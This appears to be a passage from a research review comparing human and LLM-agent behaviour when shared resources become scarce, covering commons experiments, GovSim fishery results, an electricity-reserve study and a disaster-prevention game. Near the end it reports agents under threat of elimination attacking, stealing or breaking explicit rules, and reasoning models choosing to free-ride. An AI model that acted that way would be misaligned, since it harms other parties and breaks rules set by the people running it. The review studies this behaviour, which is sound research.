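Molina Monje explains the results by saying that an unmet need narrows people's attention to the immediate problem. But the students also saved more money by breaking the rule as their need grew, so the results could have occurred without any change in how they thought. A purely selfish student would follow the rule when the quota covered their need and break it if they were even one unit short. The students in the experiment responded more gradually, which suggests that many of them accepted a small loss to follow the rule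 but not a large one.

How others had behaved mattered most when students had little need of their own. Students who had recently gone second and received less than their quota were about 8 percentage points more likely to break the quota in a round when it just covered their need. The difference shrank as their need grew and disappeared when they needed about five units more than the quota, by which point most students were breaking it anyway.

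Students who had just been inspected were 3 to 4 percentage points less likely to break the quota in the next round, but this difference was not statistically significant. Everyone faced the same chance of inspection, so the comparison measures the effect of a recent inspection, not the effect of having inspectors. Compliance fell with scarcity despite a weak fine, but the experiment can't show whether it would have fallen faster without the fine or what effect a fine large enough to deter would have had.

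Molina Monje repeated the experiment with irrigators in central Chile, some of whom belonged to the associations that distribute water there. Members followed the quota more often than non-members, but both groups complied less when the quota didn't cover their needs. The effect of unmet need was about as large as it had been among the students. Membership thus seems to have raised compliance overall, but scarcity still reduced it. People weren't randomly assigned to the associations, however, so members may have differed in other ways. Members also reacted more strongly than non-members to news that others were short of water, and took more when they heard it. Molina Monje suggests that years of drought and disputes over water had taught them to expect competition.

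## Which human motives lie behind these results, and do LLM agents have anything like them?

Fear that others will take too much is the best-supported reason people show less restraint when a resource is scarce. Concern for rank and dislike of unfairness, losses and blame can raise or lower harvests depending on the situation, and hunger matters less than most people expect. An LLM agent has no body and earns nothing, but its training or prompt could still produce similar behaviour.

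### Fear of being exploited and the wish to be fair

*Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* (Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a third of participants in social dilemma experiments contribute nothing, whatever others do. About half are conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. They only partly match what others give, so cooperation declines over time. If each member gave 90 percent of the others' average contribution in the previous round, contributions would halve in about seven rounds.

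In a shortage, conditional cooperators harvest more if they expect others to rush and less if they expect others to be careful. This fits several earlier results. The students in Navarra harvested more after seeing their pool fall, the Colombians on the imaginary canal took more when the players upstream had taken more, and the Thai fishers, who could reassure each other by talking, mostly became more careful. People may also have been learning from others what a normal harvest was, which would produce the same behavior.

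Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, show how a dislike of unequal outcomes can produce conditional cooperation. In their model, player $i$ in a group of $n$ cares about their own payoff $\pi_i$ and about how it compares with everyone else's:

$$U_i = \pi_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(\pi_j-\pi_i,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(\pi_i-\pi_j,0).$$

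Here $\alpha_i$ measures how much the player dislikes being behind and $\beta_i$ how much they dislike being ahead. Most people mind being behind more.

Suppose the four people in the lake example have an $\alpha$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.75. If everyone fishes for 5 hours, someone who switches to 6 earns 14 more but gets 19 ahead of each of the others. They dislike that as much as losing 14.25, so they stay at 5. If everyone fishes for 9 hours, which is more than selfish players would fish, someone who switches to 8 earns 4 more but falls 5 behind each of the others. They dislike that as much as losing 5, so they stay at 9. The same four people can therefore earn 150 each or only 86 each, depending on how long they expect one another to fish.

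In this model, a poorer lake does not by itself make people less restrained. If an hour on the lake earns 25 minus the total hours, instead of 45 minus the total, the best amount of time on the lake for the group falls from 5 hours each to 2.5. The same dislike of being ahead is enough to keep people at that lower level. The model therefore predicts that people who care about fairness will cut back in proportion to the resource, and that their restraint will weaken only if the shortage makes them expect less restraint from each other.

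Falk and colleagues prove that a single selfish member of such a group rules out every equilibrium in which all members harvest the same amount and take less than selfish players would. If a quarter of people are selfish, only one in ten randomly formed groups of eight has no selfish member, and if a third are selfish, only one in 25 does. Equilibria with some restraint but unequal harvests are still possible, but only if more than half the members have a dislike of being ahead that is strong relative to their dislike of being behind. Falk and colleagues doubt that this is common.

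This may explain why people who care about fairness so often behave much as selfish players are predicted to when they can neither talk to nor punish each other. In the final rounds of such games by Ostrom and her co-workers, groups of eight invested between 60 and 78 tokens in total in the shared resource. Selfish players would have invested 64 in total, and the group would have earned the most by investing 36.

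### Losses, blame and rank

People generally dislike losing an amount more than they like gaining it. A fisher who used to catch 20 fish may see a catch of 13 as a loss of 7, and risk depleting the stock to avoid it. This loss aversion could explain why people sometimes take more from a pool that shrinks than from one that was always small.

More direct evidence suggests that the effect of losses depends on people's aims. Kopelman and colleagues describe experiments by De Dreu and McCusker (1997) that presented the same payoffs in a two-person game as either gains or losses. When facing losses, people who generally try to maximise the joint result cooperated more, while those who try to maximise their own result, or their lead over others, tended to cooperate less. The threat of a loss seems to have strengthened whatever aim people already had.

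Roch and Samuelson (1997) found a similar split when regrowth was uncertain. Self-interested participants harvested more, while cooperative ones harvested the same amount or less. A shortage could therefore widen the differences between people's harvests without changing the average much. Kopelman and colleagues also point out that people sharing a resource can judge their harvest against many reference points, such as last year's catch or a neighbour's, so loss aversion rarely gives a firm prediction.

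Blame is a clearer motive. In the experiment by Rutte and colleagues described earlier, people took more of a small remainder when they could hold others responsible for the shortage. Blame also affects which remedies people accept. Samuelson (1991) told groups that they had managed a pool badly. Of the participants told that most groups did well, which suggested that their own group had been greedy, 30 percent wanted a leader for the next attempt. Of those told that the task was hard for everyone, 57 percent did. People who blame each other may harvest more and also be less willing to hand over control.

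People who care about their relative standing should show less restraint when taking more puts them ahead. Prediger and colleagues report that, among the Namibian herders who could pay to destroy a partner's money, those whose herds were in the largest third of their session were less likely to do so than those in the smallest third. Herd size didn't account for the difference between the two areas, so rank explains only part of the hostility.

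Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, found aggression towards people's own group in a much larger sample, 12,863 people from 51 countries. Two players each received 10 units and could spend some on attack or defence. An attacker who spent more than the defender took everything the defender had left. People spent more on both attack and defence when their opponent came from their own country. In a follow-up with 401 people in Britain, the difference was larger among those who felt they competed with their compatriots for resources.

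That association doesn't show that scarcity caused the aggression. When Romano and colleagues tried to increase competition within groups by offering a bonus to the highest earner, attacks did not change. Spite is not universal, either. In the anonymous experiment in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, very few people paid to harm others. But participants were less generous after learning that earlier players had been spiteful than after learning that they had been altruistic, which again fits conditional cooperation.

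### Need, hunger and real stakes

According to the theory of a "scarcity mindset", an urgent need takes up so much of people's attention that they neglect the future. The theory predicts that people facing scarcity will show less restraint, whatever others do. In *How perceived scarcity predicted cooperation during early pandemic lockdown*, Civai, Caserotti and colleagues (2022) cite experiments in which people who were short of something borrowed more and favoured immediate gains. But they also describe conflicting findings on whether scarcity makes people more selfish or more generous.

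Their own survey of 900 people in the United Kingdom did not support the prediction of selfishness. Participants imagined receiving £100 and deciding how much to give to a fund, which the local council would double and divide among 50 residents. People who had more trouble with income, groceries or healthcare gave neither more nor less than others, while those who missed social contact more were more willing to cooperate. However, the money was imaginary, and the survey compared people who may have differed in other ways.

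Scarcity may still weaken cooperation by making people less willing to enforce rules. In the two experiments in *When resources run short*, participants who experienced scarcity spent fewer tokens punishing someone for an unfair division between other people. The effect was still there two months later. One possible reason is narrowed attention, and another is that tokens are more valuable to someone who has few of them.

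*Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues, 2019) reports the most direct test of physical need, using real hunger. In two laboratory experiments, participants ate nothing after ten at night, and the researchers fed half of them before the games the next day. Blood tests confirmed the difference between the two groups. The hungry participants contributed slightly more to a group fund in one experiment and slightly less in the other, but neither difference was significant. In a field study, the researchers approached 363 people before or after lunch and asked some to share money and others to share food. Hunger had no significant effect on sharing either money or food.

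Across all of Häusser and colleagues' tasks, hunger reduced giving by only about a tenth of a standard deviation when the recipient could not respond. It had no significant effect when the players' results depended on each other's choices. Yet most of the 197 other people the researchers asked believed that hunger makes people less generous.

Skipping breakfast is a poor proxy for living through years of bad harvests, and nobody in these experiments had to cooperate over food. Still, given these results, hunger alone is unlikely to explain much of how people behave in an hour-long game. When money is at stake, scarcity can even increase restraint, as it did for Leibbrandt and Lynham's participants, who held back more when the pool was small.

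### What could produce the pattern in an LLM agent

An LLM agent could do all of this without feeling anything. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, so the first possible cause is imitation. Weber, Kopelman and Messick, in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, suggest that people in these games ask themselves, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" A model that continues a story about a hungry fisher has to produce something like an answer to that question.

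If so, the story around a game could matter to LLM agents as much as the payoffs. It can matter to people too. Kopelman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had read about entrepreneurial business strategies cooperated in 39 percent of rounds, while those who had read about cooperative strategies did so in 75 percent.

Imitation might also exaggerate the effect of scarcity. People write about what they believe as well as what they have observed, and most seem to believe that hunger makes people selfish. An agent that learned from such text could become greedier when its prompt mentioned hunger, even though hungry people in the experiments by Häusser and colleagues did not become greedier.

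Later training could have the opposite effect. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to be helpful and considerate, which may encourage it to take an equal share whatever the circumstances. An equal split is also an obvious choice, so a model can arrive at one without any concern for fairness. In a scarce pool, an agent taking an equal share would cut back enough if it divided the new sustainable yield, but not if it repeated its old share.

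A third candidate is the goal stated in the prompt. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game where groups pay into a fund to prevent a possible disaster. Four models paid even when there was no risk, and three of them paid far less when the prompt said that only the agent's own payoff mattered. The size of the risk had much less effect. The experiment did not include a prompt to maximise the group's payoff, so the models may have responded to having a clear goal or to that goal being selfish.

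Agents may also copy what others just did. If one agent overharvests and the rest follow, they behave like people who fear being exploited, although they may only be repeating a number from their prompt. Copying can also preserve restraint if a group starts with small harvests.

Finally, an agent may continue its usual harvest because it has not worked out how little of the resource will grow back. Better knowledge may not be enough to fix this. Several of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested could identify the option with the higher payoff when asked separately, but barely changed what they did in the game.

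Experimenters can separate these causes by changing one part of the game at a time.

| Explanation | Expected response to a scarcer pool | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Depends on the story and the role | The harvest changes when only the story changes, with the same payoffs |
| Training towards fair conduct | An equal share, whether or not it helps | The equal split persists even when it leaves every user below what they need |
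| Pursuit of the stated goal | Whatever best serves that goal | The harvest changes when only the goal changes, in the direction the goal implies |
| Copying other agents | A harvest close to what the others just took | The agent follows the others' harvests even when it knows that a lottery chose them |
| Poor forecasting | The old harvest continues | The harvest falls when the prompt shows the next pool for each possible choice |

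No single test is decisive. A sentence in the prompt about caring only for money gives the model a goal, but it also describes a type of person to imitate. Changing the story and the goal separately, and then together, would help show which matters more.

### Models as stand-ins for people

The economist John Horton proposed in 2023 that researchers could use language models as simulated experimental subjects. He called them *homo silicus*, after *homo economicus*, the self-interested person of economic theory. A researcher gives the model an endowment, some information and a set of preferences, then observes what it chooses. Horton repeated several classic experiments this way and got qualitatively similar results. The argument is that a model learns a rough picture of human behaviour because it is trained on so much writing about how people bargain, share and quarrel. Simulating a shortage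 is also far cheaper than running a field experiment and harms nobody.

One objection to simulating people with LLMs is that models cooperate more than people do, as they did in earlier research cited by Huynh and colleagues. Supporters of simulation can reply that a difference in average behaviour doesn't matter much if the model still changes its behaviour in the right direction. For example, a model that always harvests 3 units less than people do could still predict how much a shortage changes the harvest.

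That reply fails if the model's behavior hardly changes. In an earlier experiment with the same rules as the disaster game, human groups reached the target in half their games when the risk was 90 percent and in none when it was 10 percent. Most of the models contributed about the same at both risk levels. Supporters could answer that the models were playing helpful assistants, and that a researcher should describe to them the people they are meant to represent. A researcher who adjusts those descriptions until the results match has used the human data to produce the match, so the descriptions should then be tested on whether they predict a new experiment.

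Another objection is that the agents have nothing at stake. Real hunger changed people's choices very little in the hunger experiments, which weakens this objection. Civai and colleagues also cite a review that found little difference between real and imaginary stakes in public goods games. However, those findings don't cover people who depend on a resource for their living, whose response to scarcity matters most.

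By the estimate above, nine out of ten random groups of eight people contain at least one selfish member, who can undermine everyone else's restraint. In self-play, the agents are identical, so the group has no such mixture unless the researcher adds one. It may therefore remain stable where a human group would collapse, even if each agent imitates an average conditional cooperator well. A simulated group should include selfish members and conditional cooperators in realistic proportions.

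When an LLM agent behaves like the people in a famous experiment, the match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its training data may have included descriptions of the experiment. LLMs learn to imitate human writing, which is a reason to expect some resemblance to people, but not enough to assume it in a new kind of shortage without testing.

### Two meanings of "should"

Whether LLM agents "should" respond to scarcity as people do can be a question about prediction or about what we want from them. Agents should make human mistakes if a researcher is using them to predict how a fishing village will react to a collapse in fish stocks, but not if the village is using them to manage its quotas.

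*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second case. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share an online service with limited capacity. An assistant that makes many requests gets faster results for its user, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants can't negotiate, and they act too quickly for users to approve each decision.

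The researchers asked three inexpensive models to write strategies for several games, with either a selfish or a collective attitude, and then code them. In their common-pool game, each player harvests either moderately or intensively, which yields twice as much. If everyone harvests moderately from a full pool, each earns 2 units per round, or 40 over 20 rounds. If everyone harvests intensively, each earns 4 units in the first round and nothing afterward.

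Willis and colleagues calculate that one player who always harvests intensively earns about 46 units over 20 rounds in a group with three moderate players, but about 79 in a group of 64, because one heavy user barely affects such a large pool. They also simulated users who copied the models and attitudes that earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the group's welfare was low, even though each user had improved their own assistant's results.

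An agent that serves its user perfectly can therefore be a poor steward of a shared resource. A good steward has to find out what the resource can sustain, cut back when that amount falls, and harvest more when it recovers, rather than simply take as little as possible. The models that paid to prevent a disaster that could not happen gave up their own payoff and helped nobody. A steward also needs some way to respond to heavy users other than taking more itself.

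The two standards can require different harvests even after a shortage ends. Blanco and colleagues saw heavier harvests once they had restored the pool. An accurate simulation would reproduce them, but a good steward would harvest the same amount as if the shortage had never happened.

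## How do LLM agents respond when a shared resource becomes scarce?

When researchers slowed only the regrowth of a shared resource, LLM agents used it about as heavily as a plentiful one and depleted it. They seem to have kept to their usual level of use rather than become greedier. In a related game about preventing a disaster, most models contributed the same amount whether the risk was 10 or 90 percent. Most of the models in these experiments were inexpensive, and results for stronger models are mixed.

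### A lake shared by five copies of a model

Much of the later work builds on GovSim, the simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishery, five copies of a model share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The program then reveals all five catches and lets the agents talk, after which the remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. If fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the lake collapses. Each agent could catch 10 tonnes a month for all twelve months without harming the stock. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but replace the fishery with sheep on a pasture or factories that pollute a river.

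Of the fifteen models tested, GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for twelve months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs and GPT-4-turbo in 6, while most of the other models exhausted the resource within two months. Communication reduced overuse by about 21 percent among the four most successful models. It came too late to help the weakest models, because agents first talk to each other after the first harvest.

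As in the two-round game described earlier, emptying the lake at once can make sense for a selfish agent, which might get back only 0.4 tonnes for each tonne it leaves. But poor forecasting seems to explain more of the failures than selfish calculation does. The researchers asked each model, on its own, how much it would harvest from a given pool. No model chose a sustainable amount more than about 30 percent of the time, and models that did better on this test also made their pools last longer.

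In another experiment, researchers added one sentence to the agents' memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. The sentence did not change the payoffs, so a purely selfish agent that already understood the game would have had no reason to react to it.

### What later models changed

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model, and the same models succeeded and failed as before. GPT-4-turbo agents caught exactly 10 tonnes each, every month. GPT-4o agents also sustained the fish stock for the whole year, but they caught only about 6 tonnes each a month, 40 percent less than they could have. DeepSeek-V3, a newer model that anyone can download, did almost as well as GPT-4-turbo.

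The five GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month by each catching 20 tonnes, a fifth of the fish. When Curvo and colleagues added the sentence about the sustainable amount, each agent caught 10 tonnes a month for the whole year, the best possible result. The agents split the catch equally in both cases, but they kept it to the sustainable yield only when given the added sentence.

*Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) similarly found that most of the improvement came from the number in the sentence, not from the moral reasoning the original researchers had meant it to express, in which people ask what would happen if everyone did the same. But a number in a prompt can also work as a suggestion, so the improvement doesn't prove that the agents understood how the lake regrows.

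The framing of the game also mattered. Curvo and colleagues turned the fishery into a shared house where rubbish builds up and residents have to give something up to remove it, a game they describe as mathematically equivalent. Eight of the models that had emptied the lake also played this version, and five of them kept the house habitable for all twelve months in every run. Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion as a reason. A simpler possibility is that the agents divided the whole amount among themselves in both games, which would empty the lake but clear the house of rubbish.

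In 2024, only the largest models could sustain the lake. Silverio and colleagues later found that recent small models could too, particularly a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained specifically for step-by-step reasoning outperformed general models of similar size.

These improvements may depend on agents being able to talk to each other. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with five copies of a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, that could not communicate. With an ordinary prompt, groups lasted an average of 5.6 of the twelve rounds in the fishery, 2.6 on the pasture and 1.4 at the river. The differences between the scenarios may come from the model's training text about fishers, shepherds and factories. *Cooperate or Collapse* suggests another reason for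 a similar gap: the fishery involves only fish, while an agent on the pasture has to work out how sheep affect grass.

Groups lasted much longer, about 10 rounds on average across the three stories, when Yuan and colleagues prompted each agent to work out whether the task called for dividing the resource and then to take its own share. When they removed the part of the prompt about whether the agents' responsibilities overlapped, the agents went back to dividing the pool's full capacity, as GPT-4o-mini had done, and the average fell to 7 rounds.

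A group that does well in self-play can also fail when one member is different. Five GPT-4-turbo agents managed the lake perfectly, but when Curvo and colleagues replaced one of them with GPT-4o-mini, the lake lasted less than four months on average. With four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, it lasted the full year. The DeepSeek-V3 agents persuaded GPT-4o-mini to catch less and cut their own catches when the stock was low. In the original experiments, the share of successful runs fell from 53 to 33 percent when a newcomer with a selfish goal joined four GPT-4o agents.

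In all these experiments, the lake had the same capacity and the same regrowth rate. The agents caused any shortage themselves by taking too much, so the results show which models can sustain a resource but not how agents respond when the supply falls for reasons outside their control. *Cooperate or Collapse* leaves sudden shocks and changes in regrowth to future work.

### A reserve that regrows more slowly

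Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues imposed the scarcity themselves. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 acted as households sharing the electricity reserve described earlier. Each household produces 7.25 kilowatt-hours more than it needs during the day and uses 10 at night. Even if it stores its whole surplus in its own battery, it is 2.75 kilowatt-hours short, so the four households together need 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each round.

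The reserve starts half full, the level at which it regrows fastest. When the ratio of demand to peak regrowth is 1, the reserve can regrow just enough to replace what the households need. At 1.2 it cannot, so households that always meet their full need from it will eventually drain it.

In the prompt, the researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasted, while limiting expensive purchases from the public grid and the amount of demand it switched off. They warned that heavy withdrawals would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but they didn't ask the agents to cooperate or preserve the reserve. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the run would end after 24 rounds. The researchers ran each model ten times in each condition.

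The models sustained the reserve at ratios of 0.8 and 1, but every model overdrew it at higher ratios. The reserve gap runs from 0 (the reserve never fell below its most productive level) to 1 (it was always empty). The average gap ranged across models from 0.132 to 0.355 at a ratio of 1.1, and from 0.394 to 0.576 at 1.2. In 29 of the 30 runs at 1.2, the reserve nearly ran out.

The agents could have avoided this by slightly reducing their demand. Each could switch off up to 3 kilowatt-hours per night, and according to the paper's formulas, switching off half a kilowatt-hour each, or 5 percent of demand, would have kept the reserve above its most productive level for all 24 rounds, even at a ratio of 1.2.

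The agents made sacrifices only after the reserve was gone. Grok's reserves ran out in round 14 on average. If its agents had kept using 10 kilowatt-hours each per night, they would have had to buy about 112 kilowatt-hours from the grid by the end of the run. They bought only 28, so they must have switched off much of their flexible demand in the later rounds. By then, using less could not restore the reserve, because an empty reserve doesn't regrow unless someone puts energy into it.

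### Greedier agents or a weaker reserve?

When regrowth slowed, the agents may have asked for more, or they may have asked for the same amount from a reserve that could no longer supply it. The paper gives request sizes only for the ratio of 1.2 and doesn't report contributions, so the conditions can't be compared directly, but its formulas allow an indirect test.

A hypothetical household always stores its whole surplus, switches nothing off and requests whatever it still needs. Its requests don't depend on the reserve, so they are the same at every regrowth rate. If the agents became greedier under scarcity, their reserves should have emptied faster than those of four such households.

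The table compares the reserve gaps. The last column is from an additional test in which the reserve regrew quickly but the households needed 16.2 kilowatt-hours per round, which again gives a ratio of 1.2. The bottom row shows the researchers' calculation for self-interested players who value service in the next round 90 percent as much as service now.

| | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1.2, fast regrowth and higher need |
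|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 |
| Fixed rule | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.716 |
| Impatient self-interested players | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |

Grok's results are almost identical to those of the fixed rule in every condition, and its requests match too. At a ratio of 1.2, both requested an average of 1.11 times the peak regrowth over the first twelve rounds. Nothing suggests that Grok became greedier as the reserve regrew more slowly.

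GPT requested 1.04 times the peak regrowth, about 6 percent less than the rule did, and its reserves stayed fuller in every scarce condition.

At a ratio of 1.2, Gemini requested much more, 1.48 times the peak regrowth, or about 13.6 kilowatt-hours per round. Its reserves still lasted longer than Grok's, so its agents must also have contributed energy or requested more than the program allowed them to take. The wear on the reserves suggests that they contributed energy. At a ratio of 1, Gemini's reserves lost 2.7 kilowatt-hours of capacity, compared with about 1.5 under the fixed rule. Only energy passing in and out caused wear in that condition, so a loss of 2.7 implies withdrawals of roughly 14 kilowatt-hours per round. Gemini therefore seems to have withdrawn about as much at a ratio of 1 as it requested at 1.2.

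Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the agents to impatient optimisers, who protect their service now by sacrificing service later. At ratios of 1.1 and 1.2, this description fits Grok as well as the fixed rule does, because impatient players and the rule produce the same gaps. The additional test separates the two explanations because, when the reserve regrows quickly, even impatient players gain by looking after it, and their gap is only 0.193. Grok's was 0.717, almost exactly what the rule produces. It behaved like an agent that covers tonight's need without considering the reserve, rather than one that considers the future but undervalues it. The researchers say that their experiment can't identify what went on inside the models, and they list limited planning and a partial understanding of regrowth among the possible causes.

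The agents still became less restrained relative to what sufficiently patient self-interested players would take. As mentioned earlier, such players would preserve the reserve, which means taking less than their full need once the ratio exceeds 1. This benchmark fell while the agents' requests stayed about the same, much as the selfish harvest fell for the Colombian fishers who kept to their habits.

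The sharp change just above a ratio of 1 also depends on when the experiment stopped. Use gradually reduces the reserve's capacity, so a household that always meets its full need eventually takes too much even at a ratio of exactly 1. Under the fixed rule, the reserve would have fallen below its most productive level in round 26, two rounds after the experiment ended, so passing a 24-round test of sustainability does not show that a group did anything to conserve the resource.

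### Paying to prevent a disaster

Huynh and colleagues varied the risk of losing a resource instead of its size. In their game, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a disaster destroys it all with a probability the players know from the start.

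If each player contributes a fair share of 20 units, the group reaches the target and each player keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps all 40 units unless the disaster happens. That is worth 36 units on average when the risk is 10 percent, but only 4 when it is 90 percent. The group does better by reaching the target only when the risk is above 50 percent.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models, in self-play, in mixed pairs and with scripted partners. The table shows how much the average agent paid in self-play. The last three columns come from games in which the prompt said that only the agent's own final payoff mattered.

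| | Usual prompt, no risk | Usual prompt, average of 10% and 90% risk | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

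Under the usual prompt, every model except Grok paid close to a fair share at every positive risk level. Someone who greatly fears losing everything might reasonably prefer to keep 20 units for certain, even when the risk is small. But that fear can't explain why four of the five models also paid when there was no risk.

The selfish goal stopped most of these pointless payments, but it seldom made the models adjust their payments to the size of a real risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little when the risk was 10 percent and a fair share when it was 90 percent. Removing phrases such as "climate account" and the statement that the group "must" reach the target made little difference to most models.

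Some groups also carried out their apparent plan badly. Agents running Qwen3-235B typically paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which leaves a group at 108 units, short of the 120-unit target and still exposed to the disaster. Under the usual prompt, Qwen's groups reached the target in only 2 percent of self-play games. Grok's groups always reached it but kept paying long afterwards, and ended up with an average expected payoff of 5 units per player, when the best possible average across all risk levels was 25.5.

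Claude, Gemini and GPT barely adjusted their payments to the size of the risk, even though they could mostly tell which plan paid more. Human groups in the original experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2008) reached the target more often when the risk was high. This is the right direction, but it doesn't mean that people played better overall. At 90 percent risk, half of the human groups failed to protect their savings, while Gemini's groups always succeeded. At 10 percent risk, every human group missed the target, and some may still have paid a lot towards it, which is worse than paying nothing. The two experiments took place many years apart, with different instructions and stakes, so the comparison doesn't establish why people and models responded differently.

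### What the disaster game can show about scarcity

The disaster game varies the risk of loss rather than scarcity. Players contribute from their own 40 units, which they have whatever the risk, instead of harvesting from a shared pool. A higher risk gives them a stronger reason to contribute, while slower regrowth reduces how much a group can take. A model that ignores the risk percentage in its prompt might therefore still respond to a nearly empty lake.

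The game shows how self-play can make a behavioural default look like a decision to cooperate. Gemini's groups looked ideal at a risk of 90 percent because a fair share was the right amount to contribute. Only the games with low or no risk showed that they would have contributed the same amount regardless. Similarly, an agent that always takes 10 tonnes of fish from GovSim's lake seems to manage the fish sustainably until they regrow more slowly.

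The models do adjust these defaults somewhat to their partners. In games with scripted partners who always paid the same amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in what four of the models paid, and the risk explained almost none. But the models often responded badly. When the other five players never paid anything, the models still paid between 8 and 31 units on average, even though one agent could not reach the target alone. Some early payments make sense as a way to find out what the others will do, but Qwen and Grok each paid more than 11 units after the target had become impossible to reach. They may have failed to add up the fund's running total, which the prompt didn't show.

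The defaults differ from game to game, but each is a number that an agent can easily work out from its prompt. GPT-4o-mini took a fifth of the lake, Grok requested the unmet part of its household's demand, and most models in the disaster game contributed a sixth of the target. This could explain why information helped in GovSim but not in the disaster game. Stating the sustainable harvest gave GPT-4o-mini a new total to divide. In the disaster game, understanding the risk does not change the calculation, because a fair share of the target is 20 units at every risk level.

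If this is right, an agent's response to scarcity will depend on whether the shortage changes the number it bases its harvest on. An agent that takes a fifth of the pool will take less from a smaller pool, though still too much. An agent that takes enough to meet a fixed need will take the same amount until the pool is nearly empty. Neither will react to slower regrowth unless the prompt states the new sustainable yield or the agent calculates it.

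Willis and colleagues found some evidence that models can plan for a shrinking pool. The strategies that models wrote in advance for the study's common-pool game seemed to depend mainly on how much of the stock remained, and less on what the other players had done. Claude Haiku 4.5's selfish strategies, for example, harvested aggressively at first but more moderately in later rounds, when the stock was likely to be low. Writing a strategy in advance may lead a model to consider depletion before it happens, which a model that decides one round at a time doesn't have to do. But the study didn't vary the regrowth rate, so it doesn't show whether the strategies would suit a resource that regrows more slowly.

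### More reasoning and stronger models

Most of the models in the energy and disaster experiments are small or inexpensive. Huynh and colleagues chose models that a company might use to run many agents at once, and two of the five had no reasoning mode in the versions they tested. The results are therefore relevant to large, cheap deployments but may not apply to the most capable models.

If agents drain a reserve because they don't think ahead, more reasoning should help. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the condition with a ratio of 1.2 at a higher reasoning setting. Gemini's reserve gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Grok's hardly changed. Gemini's improvement shows that at least one of these models could find a much better course of action under the same rules and with the same goal. The other two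 did no better, so more reasoning does not reliably solve the problem.

Reasoning can also make agents less cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied a public goods game, in which each player earns more by contributing less. Models such as Llama-3.3-70B contributed at a rate of about 90 percent, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, which reason at length before they answer, averaged about 40 percent. Some of the reasoning models wrote that the best strategy for personal gain was to let others contribute.

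This seems to contradict van Erven and colleagues' finding that reasoning models did better in GovSim, but reasoning leads agents to different conclusions in the two games. In the public goods game, an agent that works out its own interest finds that it should contribute nothing. In the fishery, agents that work out the consequences see that the lake will soon be empty, and they can then agree on a limit. Better reasoning should therefore help most where a group fails because its members haven't foreseen the damage, but it may do harm where they were cooperating out of habit and had a selfish reason to stop.

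More expensive models don't always manage a shared resource better. In one of the fisheries studied by Rehm, where agents could also starve, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted an average of 10.8 of the 12 rounds, and groups of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lasted 7.8. But groups of GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models that drained the electricity reserve, lasted 10.2.

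## What do LLM agents do when running out means elimination?

When LLM agents can die or shut down for lack of a resource, some models attack, steal or break explicit rules, while others share what they have or run out without harming anyone. Their behavior often depended more on the choice of model, or on a single sentence in the prompt, than on how scarce the resource was. These experiments provide little evidence about whether agents limit their harvesting, because hardly any of them have a shared pool that agents could protect.

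### Attacks and harvests

In most of these simulations, agents draw on private reserves instead of a shared pool. Depending on the simulation, they can add to their reserves, give some away or take from each other.

Robbing a neighbour moves food from one agent to another but doesn't change how many fish are left to breed, so an attack rate doesn't measure how much agents harvest.

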